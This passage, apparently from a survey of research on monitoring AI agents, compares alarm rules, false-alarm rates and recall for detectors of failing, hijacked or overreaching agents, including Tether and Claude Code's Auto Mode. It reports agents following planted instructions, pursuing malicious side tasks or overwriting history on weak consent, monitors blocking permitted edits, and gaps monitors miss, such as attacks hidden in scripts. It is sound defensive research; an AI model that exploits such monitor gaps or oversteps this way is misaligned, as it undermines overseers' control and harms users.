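A score of 1.4 has no fixed meaning until we know how often such scores occur in good and bad runs. Suppose that scores on normal steps follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores on bad steps follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 1. Then

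log(p_bad(S) / p_good(S)) = S − 0.5

where p_bad(S) and p_good(S) are the heights of the two curves at S. The right-hand side is exactly what CUSUM adds at each step when k = 0.5. In run A, each score of 1.4 is about 2.5 times as likely on a bad step as on a normal one (e^0.9), and the four together are about 37 times as likely. The isolated score of 2.2 is only 5.5 times as likely. The threshold of 3.5 corresponds to a ratio of 33.

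Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats CUSUM in this way to detect when a language model's text starts to contain invented claims. The study also shows that accumulating a bad score can be worse than not accumulating at all. A CUSUM based on fitted bell curves took 41 tokens on average to react, because the curves described the data poorly, while a simple linear classifier that looked at each token separately took 31.

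Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, learn the ratio from data instead of assuming a shape for the curves. Their method starts with a verifier, a separate model that scores the run after each action. It then estimates

M_t = p(S_1, …, S_t | the run fails) / p(S_1, …, S_t | the run succeeds)

The ratio is the likelihood of this whole sequence of scores among failing runs divided by its likelihood among successful runs. It starts at 1, does not reset, and is calculated without assuming that the scores are independent.

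Estimating the probability of a whole sequence is difficult, so e-valuator trains a classifier for each step number. The classifier for step t takes the scores up to that point and estimates g_t, the probability that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule then gives

M_t = ((1 − g_t) / g_t) × (π / (1 − π))

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. Say that 80% of runs succeed. If the classifier also gives 80% after three steps, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) × (0.8/0.2) = 1, and the scores have told us nothing. If it gives 50%, the ratio is 1 × 4 = 4, so these scores are four times as likely in a failing run.

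Since π is fixed, M_t rises exactly when the estimated probability of success falls, so the method amounts to a single threshold on a better score, one that takes the history into account. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a weighted sum of the scores so far, with different weights for each step number. Unlike a CUSUM with a fixed k, it can learn that a low score is harmless at step two but a warning sign at step eight.

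The researchers describe the ratio as "log-optimal", which is the sense in which it accumulates evidence fastest. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, step by step, that the run will fail. The odds ensure that on successful runs she cannot expect to end with more than a dollar, whenever she stops. An e-process is a record of her money under some strategy of this kind. The theorem says that

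E_fail[log M_τ] ≥ E_fail[log M′_τ]

for every other e-process M′ and every rule τ for when to stop. On failing runs, in other words, no permitted strategy has a higher expected logarithm of money than the true ratio.

This result applies to the true ratio, but e-valuator uses an estimate. It also concerns average growth, so it does not guarantee the earliest alarm on any particular run, and the ratio cannot recover information that the verifier's scores lack. Nor does the result show that the ratio is better than CUSUM. CUSUM is not an e-process, because of its floor at zero, but it has its own guarantee for a different problem, in which a run starts out normal and goes wrong partway through. If each increment is the true log ratio, no rule with the same average time between false alarms detects the change faster than CUSUM, at least in the limit of rare false alarms.

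E-valuator is also difficult to use on desktop agents because few successful runs are long. Only about a dozen of the 290 successful runs in the CURA study lasted more than 50 steps. E-valuator sets aside half of the calibration runs for choosing the threshold, so a classifier for step 51 would have 51 scores as inputs and only about six successes to learn from. Sharing one classifier between neighbouring steps might help.

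### Does the learned ratio work better?

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of question answering. They used three pairings of agent and verifier. In two, the agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the probability of success after each call. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step, and a process-reward model, trained to judge individual reasoning steps, scored its work. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits.

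One of their comparisons applied a calibrated threshold directly to the verifier's score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at a false-alarm budget of 0.4 were:

| Rule | Failed runs caught (power) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Uncalibrated: alarm when the estimated chance of success falls below 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

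Power, also called recall, is the share of failures a monitor catches. E-valuator had more than twice the power of the calibrated threshold while staying within the budget. The uncalibrated rule exceeded the budget, which shows that an operator cannot simply use the budget as the threshold.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the power figures, because the calibrated threshold used less than a third of its false-alarm budget. One possible reason is that a language model asked for a probability tends to give round numbers. Many runs then have the same lowest score, and the threshold can only include or exclude them together. Comparing both rules at the same realised false-alarm rate would be useful. A budget of 0.4 is also very loose, since few users would accept an assistant that interrupts 31% of the tasks it is about to complete correctly.

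Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, reached a more favourable view of the simple rule, a single calibrated threshold. They compared it with two versions of e-valuator, using the same scores and calibration data for all three. One test used mathematics solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct). Two others involved detecting harmful content, one in single responses (FineHarm) and one in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving (Red Teaming).

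The results for power were mixed. On mathematics, the single threshold, calibrated by the stricter of two methods, did about as well as e-valuator with a calibrated threshold. It did better than e-valuator on FineHarm and worse on Red Teaming. But it fired earlier on all three datasets. On mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than e-valuator did.

In both studies, a plain threshold kept false alarms within the budget once the researchers had calibrated it. Both also stress that a monitor depends on the quality of its verifier. They disagree about whether learning a ratio on top of the scores is worthwhile. Differences between the verifiers may explain part of this, because combining a score with earlier ones adds less when each score is already informative. In the e-valuator study, the verifiers' AUROC ranged only from 0.59 to 0.70. The verifier that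 Schirmer and colleagues used for mathematics was strong enough for monitors to catch over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers at a budget of about 0.3.

Neither study tested computer-use agents. Mathematics solutions and chat transcripts have no screens or files, and their steps don't change anything outside the text. On HotpotQA, e-valuator needed an average of 3.2 steps to detect a failing run, and many desktop agents take more steps than that to find the right menu.

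On desktop runs, Kumar and colleagues tried replacing CUSUM with an e-process, a running bet that each step will look unusual compared with successful runs. It fired earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failures. They also tried keeping CUSUM and using token counts alone as the score. This caught 34% of failures at the 10% budget and 38% at the 20% budget, while CURA caught 42% and 61%. Raising an alarm at a fixed step caught 34% at the 10% budget (step 40) and 47% at the 20% budget (step 26). At the 5% budget, CURA and the token-count score caught about the same share of failures.

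This and Itkin's study of invented claims both suggest that a better score helps more than a more sophisticated rule. In Itkin's study, replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one that still scored each token separately cut the average reaction time from 31 tokens to 18. Adding memory reduced it to between 11 and 13. Accumulation accounted for about a quarter of the total reduction.

### Measuring delay

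Comparisons of speed depend heavily on how researchers measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the fraction of the run completed before the alarm, averaged over the failures the monitor caught. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps before rejection among unsuccessful runs. They do not say how they count failures that never trigger an alarm, but they seem to use the full length of those runs. On the MATH dataset, many of e-valuator's alarms came right after the first step, but the average was 5.5 steps at a budget of 0.3.

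The choice can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose ten runs each fail after 20 steps. Monitor A catches four of them at step 5. Monitor B catches the same four at step 5 and another four at step 15.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average delay, caught failures only | 25% of the run | 50% of the run |
| Average steps, counting misses at full length | 14 | 12 |

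B does at least as well as A on every run, but it looks slower on the first measure because it also catches the difficult cases. The same effect could account for some of e-valuator's apparent slowness on Red Teaming, where it caught more failures than the single threshold. The effect cannot easily explain the result on FineHarm, where the single threshold caught more failures and fired earlier.

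CURA's lead times show the same effect. Loosening the budget from 5% to 10% to 20% lowers the threshold, so the alarm on any given run comes at the same step or earlier. But the median lead time falls from 42 steps to 31 to 19, because the lower threshold also catches failures the higher one would have missed, and those tend to have shorter lead times.

All of these measures count from the start or the end of the run. An operator usually wants to know how long the monitor takes to react after something goes wrong. If an agent makes its mistake at step 17 of a 20-step run and the alarm comes at step 18, the monitor took only one step to react, even though 90% of the run is over. To measure this delay, someone has to label where each failure began.

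Itkin had such labels, and the results are sobering. In theory, a detector that allows one false alarm per hundred tokens must wait at least

ln(100) / D

tokens on average, where D is the average evidence that each token supplies. (This is an approximation, and more accurate when false alarms are rarer.) Itkin estimated D at about 3.5, which gives a minimum of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 among the cases they caught, but they caught under a third. With the missed cases included, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens.

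### Before or after the action

Even a reaction time of one step is too slow to prevent some harms. CURA's score for a step includes how long the action took and how much the screen changed, so it isn't complete until the action is over, and the alarm can stop only the next action at the earliest. If the agent deletes the user's photographs, the alarm may help someone restore them from a backup, but it can't stop the deletion.

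Accumulation makes this worse. In the example above, if the deletion produced the isolated score of 2.2, the CUSUM total would rise to 1.7 and then fall back to zero over the next few normal steps without triggering an alarm.

A monitor that checks the proposed action before it runs, as DeAction does, can stop that kind of harm if its model detects the danger. It needs a standard for judging the action, such as the user's request or written rules about what is unsafe. Dubey's monitor and CURA don't, because they only learn what healthy runs look like.

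Timing and accumulation are separate choices, though. A monitor could score each proposed action, add the score to a running total, and hold the action that takes the total past the threshold. In run A, that would block the fourth action but not the first three. This could help prevent the kind of harm that Tian and colleagues studied, where commands that each look ordinary do damage together. Blocking the later action would be enough only if the earlier ones were reversible.

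It seems sensible for an operator to check each irreversible action, such as deleting, sending or paying, before it happens, and to accumulate evidence over several steps for everything else. An agent that has spent thirty steps in the wrong settings menu has mostly wasted time, so the monitor can wait a few more steps to be sure. None of the studies above tested this combination on desktop agents.

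## Why can an accurate monitor still raise too many false alarms?

Recall measures how a monitor handles bad runs, and the false-alarm rate measures how it handles good ones. How many of its alarms are false also depends on how common bad runs are and how many times the monitor checks each run. A monitor with good test results can therefore send its operator mostly false alarms.

### When unsafe runs are rare

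Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 1% are unsafe. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 80 of the 100 unsafe runs, but it also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision is 80/575, or about 14%, so roughly six out of seven alarms are false. In general,

precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of runs that are unsafe, R is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. For the same monitor, precision changes enormously with q:

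| Share of runs that are unsafe | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 14% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 62 |

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the monitor caught all 100 unsafe runs in the original example, precision would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% would raise precision to about 50%.

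Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it in intrusion detection systems and called it the "base-rate fallacy". Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time never became viable because they raised too many false alarms. He adds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

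A monitor's alarms are more likely to be correct on a benchmark than in ordinary use because benchmarks contain far more bad cases. In MisActBench, 44% of the steps were misaligned, and DeAction's best version had a precision of 90%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 10% if only 1% of steps were misaligned. Precision also falls when an agent improves. CURA's precision was 61% when a fifth of the runs failed, but it would be about 25% for an agent that failed one run in twenty, even if the monitor worked just as well.

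*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, the bad ones made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share.

The researchers then ran their own tests on agents that call tools such as email and banking services. The detectors read the record of a finished session and judged whether planted instructions had hijacked the agent. The main dataset, AgentDrift, consists of 12,536 synthetic sessions. The table gives the results for a stream of sessions in which 2% are hijacked:

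| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools used and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |

The first two detectors used thresholds that caught 80% of the attacks in their training data. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, used its own decision rule. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the logistic regression would catch about 15 of them and also flag 188 safe sessions.

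Precision also depended on what the safe sessions looked like. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of the ordinary safe sessions but 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose users often ask for bulk deletions or large payments should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose users mostly edit documents, even with the same monitor and threshold.

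One detector in the study, which used the full text of each session, reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the test set, but it had largely learned how the dataset's creators generated the text. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary safe training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones. On sessions from another benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.520, close to chance.

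### When the monitor checks many times

The 5% in the first example applied to a whole run. If it applies to each check instead, the false alarms build up. Let p be the probability that one check of a safe run raises a false alarm. If the monitor makes n checks and they are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm during the run is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because the run avoids an alarm only if all n checks do. With p = 5%, ten checks give 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, and thirty checks give 79%. To hold a 30-step run to 5%, the operator needs a rate per step of

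p = 1 − 0.95^(1/30) ≈ 0.17%

or about one false alarm in 585 checks.

In practice, checks of the same run are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives bounds that hold however the checks are related:

p ≤ P(at least one false alarm) ≤ min(1, np)

If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a run with ten checks has between a 5% and a 50% chance of raising at least one. The chance is 5% when the false alarms always occur together. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm because of an unusual desktop theme may do so at every step, so ten checks interrupt no more runs than one would. The chance rises to 50% when the false alarms never occur in the same run, because each check then interrupts a different 5% of runs.

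The upper bound also gives a simple way to set the false-alarm rate per step, by dividing the false-alarm budget for the run by the number of steps. For a 5% budget and 30 steps, this gives 0.167%, only slightly stricter than the 0.171% allowed if false alarms were independent. If false alarms tend to cluster, though, this rate is much stricter than necessary, and the monitor will miss unsafe actions that it could have caught within the budget.

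A better solution is to count whole runs instead of individual steps. Kumar and colleagues chose CURA's threshold by counting how many successful runs triggered an alarm at any step, which automatically accounts for dependence between steps.

DeAction's false-alarm rate of about 7%, by contrast, is per step. If false alarms were independent, a run as long as the 17-step slide task would have about a 70% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because false alarms cluster and many everyday steps are easier to judge than those in the benchmark.

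The alarm unit is the action, run or whole user task against which a false alarm is counted. Suppose an agent attempts each of 50 tasks twice, and every attempt is a safe run of 30 steps. The monitor raises 30 false alarms, which fall in 20 of the 100 runs and 16 of the 50 tasks.

| Alarm unit | Units with a false alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 30 of 3,000 | 1% |
| Run | 20 of 100 | 20% |
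| Task | 16 of 50 | 32% |

All three rates are correct. If every alarm stops the agent until the user responds, the relevant rate is per run or per task. If an alarm only makes the agent propose a different action, as in DeAction, the rate per step may be enough. A false-alarm budget of 5% means little unless the operator specifies whether it applies per step, per run or per task.

### Why AUROC can pick the wrong monitor

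AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it does not depend on a threshold or on how common unsafe runs are. But an operator has to choose one threshold and accept the resulting errors.

Suppose two monitors score the same 10 unsafe runs and 20 safe ones. Monitor A ranks two safe runs highest, followed by all 10 unsafe runs and then the other 18 safe ones. Monitor B ranks six unsafe runs highest, followed by 10 safe runs, the other four unsafe runs, and the remaining 10 safe ones.

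| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe runs caught with at most 1 false alarm (5%) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Unsafe runs caught with at most 2 false alarms (10%) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Monitor A has the better AUROC, but it catches no unsafe runs within a 5% false-alarm budget. Two of the 20 safe runs have the highest scores, so any threshold low enough to flag an unsafe run also flags both of them, a false-alarm rate of 10%. These two runs lower the AUROC only slightly, because every unsafe run still scores higher than the other 18 safe runs.

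AUROC is also equal to the average recall over every possible false-alarm rate:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ R(f) df

where R(f) is the recall at false-alarm rate f. The range from 0 to 5% contributes at most 0.05 to this average. A monitor that catches nothing in that range can therefore still have an AUROC of 0.95. Most of the average comes from thresholds that would interrupt 20%, 50% or 90% of safe runs, which no operator would choose.

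In one real example, Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with two language models on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes tool-using agents to planted instructions. AUROC was almost the same, at 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both versions flagged close to 90% of the hijacked runs, but the Llama version also flagged 17.3% of the safe runs, compared with 3.8% for the Claude version. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

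The estimate for Claude is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 safe runs. Its advantage also disappeared on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31% of safe sessions, compared with 22% for Llama. Operators therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on work like their own, since neither AUROC nor a result from another benchmark can replace that measurement.

### Gao's audit of activation probes

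Gao studied this gap between ranking and alarms in monitors that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to use these numbers to make a prediction, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. In Gao's timing test, reading out the activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

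The audit covered four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor predicts whether a user's input concerns a high-stakes situation. In LASR, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out planted instructions it has just read. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent will fail a task in a web application for managing customers.

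For each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text of the conversation, with one that also used a probe. He set the thresholds on separate data for budgets of 5% and 10%.

| Setting | AUROC: text only → with probe | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.940 → 0.957 | 38% → 64% | 67% → 74% |
| LASR | 0.899 → 0.935 | 61% → 72% | 74% → 78% |
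| AgentDojo | 0.786 → 0.799 | 5% → 3% | 58% → 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 → 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Probes clearly helped in the first two settings. In Models Under Pressure, a modest gain in AUROC came with a very large gain in recall at the 5% budget, so AUROC can understate an improvement as well as overstate one. The recall gain at the 10% budget was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. In LASR, about a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain remained when Gao removed them. Still, neither monitor reached the 80% minimum recall he had set before looking at these results.

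The AgentDojo results were much worse. The agent, built on the Qwen2.5-7B model, attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a detection if the monitor raised an alarm on at least one unsafe attempt, and a false alarm if it did so on at least one safe attempt. A case with both kinds of attempt could therefore count towards both rates. In total, 38 cases had at least one unsafe attempt and 75 had at least one safe attempt.

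A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. Gao's main probe, which used only the activations at the final token, had a lower AUROC of 0.803 but detected two cases at the 5% budget and 20 at the 10% budget.

Unlike the figures for monitors A and B, these two AUROC figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.922 measures how well one probe ranked single attempts and 0.803 measures how well the other ranked whole cases. Part of the gap between 0.922 and zero detections may therefore come from the switch from attempts to cases. To stay within the budget, the threshold has to be above the score of the most suspicious of up to ten safe attempts in nearly every case, which is much harder than ranking one attempt above another.

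The monitors also exceeded their false-alarm budget. At thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, the main probe raised them on 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each raised them on 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases. The text-only monitor had the same problem, so the use of activations can't be the cause.

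An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between programs. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving Slack. The Slack figure is unreliable because it is based on only two false alarms, but a user who works mostly in one program may see false alarms much more or less often than the average user.

Gao required at least 40 unsafe cases for the AgentDojo test but got 38, so he formally classes the evidence as insufficient. The two missing cases make little difference to the finding that the probe detected none at the 5% budget. If the probe really detected 10% of such cases, it would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time.

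The choice of ten attempts is a more serious limitation, because an ordinary user may run a task only once. Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case, in ten versions. Only four versions had enough safe cases to set a threshold for the 5% budget, and in those the text-only monitor's recall ranged from 5% to 36%. The reported 5% for ten attempts is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor would do on a single run. The test also covered only one model and one kind of attack.

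ST-WebAgentBench had too few safe calibration cases to set a threshold even for the 10% false-alarm budget. Gao treats this as a failure to produce a usable alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, but reporting that as a success would be misleading.

Training a monitor for the range of false-alarm rates that the operator will accept might reduce false alarms. Gao tried this on LASR, using a training objective that considered only false-alarm rates up to 10%. At the 10% budget, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so someone choosing by AUROC would have rejected the better alarm. But Gao had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a separate version for the 5% budget reduced recall from 72% to 57%, so the method needs further testing.

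### Good ranking, late alarms

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when predicting task failure. Its monitor learns from logs of past runs with known outcomes. After each step, it estimates whether the run will end in failure within the next three steps.

The researchers measured ranking with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision across recall levels. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common positive cases are, and random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives. The table compares results for WebArena (browser tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). The alarm thresholds allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs in the calibration data.

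| | WebArena | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.900 | 0.557 |
| AUPRC of a random monitor | 0.363 | 0.070 |
| Failed runs caught | 28.7% | 96.5% |
| Failed runs caught with more than three steps left | 0.7% | 17.8% |

AUPRC was far higher on WebArena, but alarms there caught fewer than a third of the failures and almost never came early. One reason is probably how AUPRC counts cases. Only 8% of the WebArena runs succeeded, so if successful and failed runs were similar in length, nearly nine-tenths of the negative examples were early steps from runs that later failed. A monitor could therefore get a high AUPRC by distinguishing the end of a failed run from its beginning. The false-alarm rate depends instead on whether the monitor can distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

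A later version of the study added about 1,600 WebArena runs by newer agents, which raised the share of successful runs to 22%. AUPRC fell to 0.836, but the monitor caught 51% of the failures before the final step, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. This fits the explanation above, since the monitor had more successful runs to learn from, although the newer agents' failures may also have been easier to recognise.

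Alarms still came very late. On average, only 3.5% of the run remained after an alarm, counting missed failures as zero. Huang and colleagues then trained a version to predict failure from any point in the run, instead of only near the end. It caught 66% of the failures with 40% of the run remaining on average, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 9.1%. But every task in the test set had also appeared in the training set, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks usually fail, and it might give much less warning on new tasks.

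## How often do tested monitors interrupt safe work?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from coding agents, which work through a command line and leave an exact record of every command. Researchers have tested monitors much less on agents that work through the screen. Even for coding agents, the published false-alarm rates can look contradictory. Two groups tested versions of the same monitor on harmless work and reported rates of 0.4% and 35%.

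### Tether and Auto Mode on the same runs

The higher figure comes from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which compares a monitor of the same name with a language-model judge. To find out what a command does, the monitor runs it in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or send data. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request. Tether then translates the record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a written policy. If the policy permits all of them, the changes take effect and the request goes out. Otherwise Tether discards both.

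The policy is stateful, meaning that the verdict on one action can depend on earlier ones. Every file has a label, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs exactly the same upload command again. The copy changes the report's label:

σ(report) ← σ(inventory) = Sensitive

where σ(file) is the label of a file's contents. A rule that permits uploads only of Public files will allow the first upload and block the second. A monitor that read each command in isolation could not tell the two apart.

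For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source implementation of Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5. Auto Mode is a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A second, "policy-aware" version also received written instructions containing Tether's rules and each task's lists of permitted files and hosts.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering across several services). Each alarm applies to a whole run. A run is labeled harmless if the benchmark's creators gave the agent only an ordinary task, and an attack if they also gave it a malicious side task.

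| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, policy-aware | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, policy-aware | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

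Tether has by far the best results on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, policy-aware Auto Mode flagged only a third as many harmless runs as Tether but missed two attacks. An operator who mainly wants to avoid interruptions might reasonably prefer Auto Mode there.

Tether's perfect recall was measured only on runs in which it could trace and model every action. The test excluded runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent was allowed to edit. A language model has at least some chance of catching that last kind. The researchers also refined the policy by testing each draft on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. The low false-alarm rates therefore partly reflect how well the policy fits these benchmarks, and a policy for a new workplace would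 probably do worse at first.

Some of Tether's false alarms are debatable. In 50 of the 74 harmless runs it flagged, the agent had edited a protected file, such as the system's list of user accounts, without being asked to. In another seven, it had contacted a host not mentioned in the task. Sistla and colleagues think both kinds of alarm were justified, but this is less clear for the edits, because some were a normal part of installing a package. The remaining 17 were plain errors. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether treats any file a command opens as one the agent has read.

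Auto Mode made different mistakes. Most of its false alarms blocked file edits that the task had explicitly allowed. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't show what the script does. The policy-aware version was given the list of permitted hosts but enforced it inconsistently. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts when the researchers retested the same run.

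### Anthropic's own figures for Auto Mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from the company's own employees at work. A tool call is a single action, such as a shell command or a web request. Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed that the calls were harmless.

Many actions never reach the language model. Auto Mode lets through tools that can only read, and file edits inside the user's project. Everything else goes to a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews whatever the quick one flagged. Both see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk the monitor into a bad decision. The slower check removes most false alarms and costs some recall:

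| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The middle column is based on only 52 cases, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

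Part of the gap between 0.4% and 35% arises because the first rate is per checked call and the second is per run. If each checked call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run with 15 checked calls would have about a 6% chance of at least one, which matches the LinuxArena result. Reaching 35% would take nearly 110 calls, so the difference in units probably doesn't explain all of the MonitoringBenchHonest result. The type of work may explain much of the rest. System administrators mostly edit files outside any project folder, and those edits do go to the language model. The underlying models also differed. Anthropic's test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other used Sonnet 5.

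Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm is at most about 10%, but it could easily be several times the false-alarm rate per call. Most blocks don't reach the user, because Auto Mode first tells the agent to find a safer route.

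Without Auto Mode, Claude Code by default asks the user to approve commands and file changes, which also interrupts safe work. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that people stop reading such requests, but it measures only missed dangerous commands, not interruptions of safe work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with Auto Mode than under the previous default.

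### When half the alarms are false

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, looked only at the alarms. They ran three published monitors (AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard) on recorded runs of tool-using agents from two benchmarks, testing four combinations of monitor and benchmark. In total, 239 of 510 alarms were false, meaning that the benchmark labels the run as safe. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations.

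The researchers call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false (one minus precision), not the share of safe runs that set off an alarm (the false-alarm rate). The two can differ widely. For Default Auto Mode, 77 of 250 alarms on MonitoringBenchHonest were false (31%), as were 78 of 220 on LinuxArena (35%). Yet its false-alarm rate was 35.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.7% on LinuxArena, because LinuxArena has far more safe runs for each attack. The 510 alarms alone are therefore not enough to determine how often these monitors interrupt safe work, which also depends on how many safe runs passed without an alarm, or how many unsafe runs the monitors missed.

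Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to help a reviewer find the false alarms quickly. Starting with the alarms that the monitor scored as least risky worked about as well as checking them in random order. Of the first 27 alarms reviewed this way, 12 were false, compared with about 13 expected from a random order.

Their alternative trains a second model to rank the alarms. For each combination, it learns from 40 runs that someone has confirmed as safe and that triggered no alarm, along with a pool of alarms without labels. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the only labelled examples are of one kind. The difficulty is that the 40 runs are unrepresentative: the monitor accepted them, whereas a false alarm is a safe run that the monitor rejected. The method therefore moves each confirmed run part of the way towards the alarms before using it as an example:

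s = (1 − λ) f(h) + λ f(h̃)

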